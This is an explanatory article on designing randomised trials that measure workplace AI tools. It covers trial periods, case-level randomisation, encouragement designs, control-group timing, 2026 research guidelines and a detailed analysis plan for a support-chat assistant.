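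A trial period tests willingness to use a tool better than an application form. The firm gives everyone the tool for two weeks, then randomly chooses which of those who used it may keep it. However, the control group has by then learned from the tool, which makes the later difference between the groups smaller. Some of the control group will also resent losing the tool and turn to a private chatbot, or refuse to continue, as some of METR's developers did.

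Both designs show which workers in the control group would have used the tool, which simple random access does not. Researchers can then compare willing workers in the treatment and control groups and see, for instance, whether the weakest of them gain most. However, the estimate applies only to willing workers. To forecast the average effect of a general launch, the firm has to multiply the estimate by the share of willing workers and assume that the rest would gain nothing.

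After a trial, researchers can similarly drop a group with low take-up from both arms. Another World Bank post gives the example of a business course that only 10% of illiterate people took up. Excluding them can increase power, but the estimate then applies only to people who can read.

### Randomising whether each suggestion appears

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A scoring formula recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit in all 1,891 hearings, and the judge saw the recommendation in half of them, chosen at random case by case. The formula was far simpler than generative AI, but the same design can be used to study generative AI.

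The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of hearings where the judge saw it and 69.9% of hearings where the judge did not. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, far less than the 75.5% match rate might suggest, and it did not make decisions more accurate. A trial that randomised access by worker could make the same comparison if it also stored suggestions for the control group without showing them. Randomising by case adds a comparison within each worker, so a firm can find out which kinds of suggestion help and whether they help more at busy times.

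The design requires that a recommendation in one case doesn't affect the next. To make this more credible, Ben-Michael and colleagues considered only first arrests. But office workers learn from the suggestions they see. If a suggestion saves 10 seconds in its own chat and teaches the agent something that saves 4 seconds in every later chat, comparing chats with and without suggestions will measure only the 10 seconds. Where agents handle several chats at once, randomising whole shifts is safer than randomising chats.

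Health researchers call repeated randomisation of this kind a *micro-randomised trial*. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes HeartSteps, a phone app that randomly sent people a suggestion to walk, a suggestion to move briefly, or nothing. Such trials can randomise each participant hundreds or thousands of times. The probabilities need not be equal, so a researcher can make messages less likely if frequent interruptions would annoy people or teach them to ignore the messages. Some moments should not be randomised, because an app should never prompt someone who is driving and a support tool should never hide a safety warning.

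Micro-randomized trials are best at measuring immediate effects. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), a recent application to AI, estimates only immediate effects. The results also depend on how often suggestions appeared during the trial. Agents who read suggestions that appear in every other chat may stop reading them once they appear in every chat.

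### Randomising how strongly the firm encourages use

The three companies in Cui and colleagues' study differed in how strongly they encouraged Copilot use, but also in their staff, dates and kinds of work, so comparing them can't show the effect of encouragement. A single firm could measure that effect by randomising encouragement among its own staff.

In the earlier firm, occasional use adds 4 units and regular use adds 10. With access alone, 40% of workers become occasional users and 30% become regular users, so the ITT effect is 4.6. The firm also gives a third group of workers access plus weekly coaching. In that group, 30% become occasional users and 50% become regular users, so the ITT effect is 6.2. Coaching therefore adds an average of 1.6 units per worker, an estimate that relies only on random assignment and the absence of spillovers. The firm can compare this gain with the cost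 of the coaching.

The third group also makes it possible to separate the effects of occasional use (a) and regular use (b), because there are now two equations:

0.4a + 0.3b = 4.6 and 0.3a + 0.5b = 6.2.

Their solution is a = 4 and b = 10. One treatment group would have provided only the first equation.

This calculation is sensitive to its assumptions that coaching affects output only through use, and that the people it turns into regular users gain as much as other regular users. If these additional regular users gained 6 units instead of 10, the second ITT effect would be 5.4, and the equations would give 6.2 for occasional use and 7.1 for regular use. The estimates are also imprecise. If the three groups are equally large and each ITT effect has a standard error of 1, the standard errors of a and b are about 4.0 and 3.3. Most firms will find the value of the coaching more useful than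 these estimates.

### A fixed date for the control group

Alibaba's trial ran for four weeks, but Microsoft's ended early because of requests from control developers. If a firm announces at the start when everyone will get the tool, control workers have less reason to look for a substitute or feel cheated. A fixed date also stops managers from ending the trial as soon as the results look good.

The wait for access has to be short enough for people to accept, so the trial may miss slow effects. Some workers in the control group may also postpone tasks until they get the tool, which would lower the group's output and make the tool look better. Researchers can check for this by looking for a drop in output in the last weeks before the control group gets access and a jump afterwards.

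If researchers keep collecting data after the launch, they can also measure how much the treatment group's longer experience with the tool is worth.

### What the 2026 guidelines recommend

*Principles and Guidelines* makes 33 recommendations, which include tracking use objectively, defining compliance in advance, recording partial compliance continuously and checking whether compliance differs between groups. It gives the example of defining compliance as using the assigned tool in more than 80% of tasks. That threshold would be a poor choice for a tool like Alibaba's, which agents used in 29% of chats on an average day. If a tenth of agents passed the threshold, dividing the effect of access by 0.1 would imply a 56% cut in the time taken to identify a problem, an extreme case of coarsening bias.

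Researchers should also describe the treatment in enough detail for others to repeat it, including the model version, settings, prompts, interface and instructions to workers. The guidelines advise fixing the model version and giving the control group the same interface without the AI features. They recommend registering the plan beforehand, choosing one main outcome, disclosing every deviation and sharing data and code. For new causal claims, they set a stricter threshold of p < 0.005 instead of 0.05, with some leeway for replications and very large registered trials.

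Much of this is difficult inside a firm. The stricter threshold requires about 70% more workers, on top of the increase for partial use. The pooled Copilot estimate, based on 4,867 developers, has a p-value of about 0.011 and would not meet it. A firm that rents a model may be unable to stop the vendor from updating it, and a firm that discovers a dangerous fault shouldn't wait until the trial ends to fix it. An identical interface is feasible for a suggestion box but hardly feasible for an assistant built into email, documents and meetings. Screen recordings and keyboard logs would measure use well, but employees may work differently when their employer is watching.

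Informed consent is reasonable to ask for, but it creates a further conflict because it tells control workers what they are missing. Microsoft sent its control group no messages about the Copilot study. Registration can also be difficult for firms that run trials to make business decisions, as the companies in the Copilot study did.

According to the guidelines, their demands are heavy and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. They rule out a lighter version because the recommendations depend on one another. That seems too strict for firms. A company that can't share its data can still write down its main outcome before random assignment and keep the original assignment list. Both steps prevent serious errors and take almost no effort.

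### An analysis plan for a support-chat trial

Suppose a firm with 2,000 support agents wants to test an assistant that proposes a diagnosis and a solution in each chat. It divides the agents into fifths by past performance and gives access to a randomly chosen half of each fifth. The other agents see standard replies in the same panel, and the assistant generates suggestions for their chats but doesn't display them. The trial lasts ten weeks, and the firm announces at the start that everyone will get the assistant the day after it ends. The firm registers the whole plan before randomly assigning access.

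**The main estimate.** The outcome is the number of problems an agent resolves per paid hour during the first eight weeks. A problem counts as resolved if the customer doesn't return with it within three days, so agents can't improve the figure by rushing. Each agent counts once, however many chats she handles. The ITT effect is β in

Y = α + β × Z + δ × Y₀ + (a term for each fifth) + error,

where Z is 1 for agents assigned to the assistant and Y₀ is the agent's output before the trial. If Y₀ has a correlation of 0.7 with Y, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting an ITT effect of 0.09 standard deviations at the 5% level. With use in 30% of chats, this corresponds to an effect of 0.3 standard deviations for use in every chat. Agents stay in their assigned group whatever they do. If more agents resign from one group than from the other, the firm also reports bounds.

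Adherence is complete if the agent sends the suggestion unchanged. It is partial if she copies and edits the suggestion but keeps at least half of the words in either the diagnosis or the solution, in their original order. Anything else counts as no adherence.

Suppose the assistant proposes "Your exchange is delayed. I will ask the warehouse to speed it up", and the agent changes this to "Your exchange is delayed, so I will refund you today". The agent keeps 6 of the 13 words, including all four words of the diagnosis, so adherence is partial. A single score for the whole message would not show that the agent kept the diagnosis but changed the remedy. A word count can also mislead, since adding "not" before "delayed" keeps every word and reverses the meaning. Two people who don't know the agents' results therefore check a random sample of 300 edited messages.

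The firm also applies the word rule to messages that agents typed themselves, including those in the control group. If 37% of messages in the treatment group match a suggestion and 10% in the control group match a hidden one, the share of treatment-group messages that match for a reason other than coincidence is roughly (0.37 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 30%.

**Alternative definitions.** The firm reports all of the following estimates together, regardless of which looks best. The figures are invented and based on the assumption that access raises output by 3%.

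| Definition of use | First stage | Effect on output | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (effect of access) | – | 3% | Assignment does not affect other agents' output |
| Sent at least one suggestion in eight weeks | 80% | 3.8% | Agents who never sent one gained nothing from access |
| Share of chats with complete or partial adherence | 30% | 10% | Suggestions had no effect in chats where agents did not send them |
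| Share of chats with complete adherence | 20% | 15% | Edited suggestions had no effect |
| Share of chats with a suggestion on screen for three seconds | 75% | 4% | Suggestions had no effect if they appeared more briefly |

The third row is the main estimate of the effect of use. The last three rows also extrapolate to use in every chat, so the firm should show how many agents came close to that level.

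To separate what treated agents have learned from the help they are currently getting, the software hides suggestions from them during a random half of their shifts in the last two weeks. Suppose that, in the same number of hours, control agents resolve 100 problems, while treated agents resolve 102 without suggestions and 105 with them. Earlier learning then accounts for 2 of the additional problems, and the assistant's current help accounts for 3. The main estimate excludes these two weeks because treated agents have the assistant for only half of the time.

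**The log.** The firm keeps these fields for both groups and never overwrites them.

| Fields | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Original assignment, date of access, team, hours worked, date of leaving | Estimating the ITT effect and checking for spillovers and unequal departures |
| Model version, instructions to the model, outages | Detecting changes in the treatment |
| Full text of each suggestion, time of creation, shown or hidden, seconds on screen | Separating reading from sending, and measuring coincidental matches |
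| Clicks, copies and the final message | Classifying adherence, including under rules that someone proposes later |
| Start and end of each chat, number of other open chats, rating, repeat contact | Measuring speed and quality |
| Visits to outside AI tools on work devices | Estimating contamination |

Managers should not see any agent's adherence figures, and the firm should tell agents this before the trial. Otherwise agents may send suggestions they don't need, just as employees under the 200-a-month quota submitted queries they didn't need.
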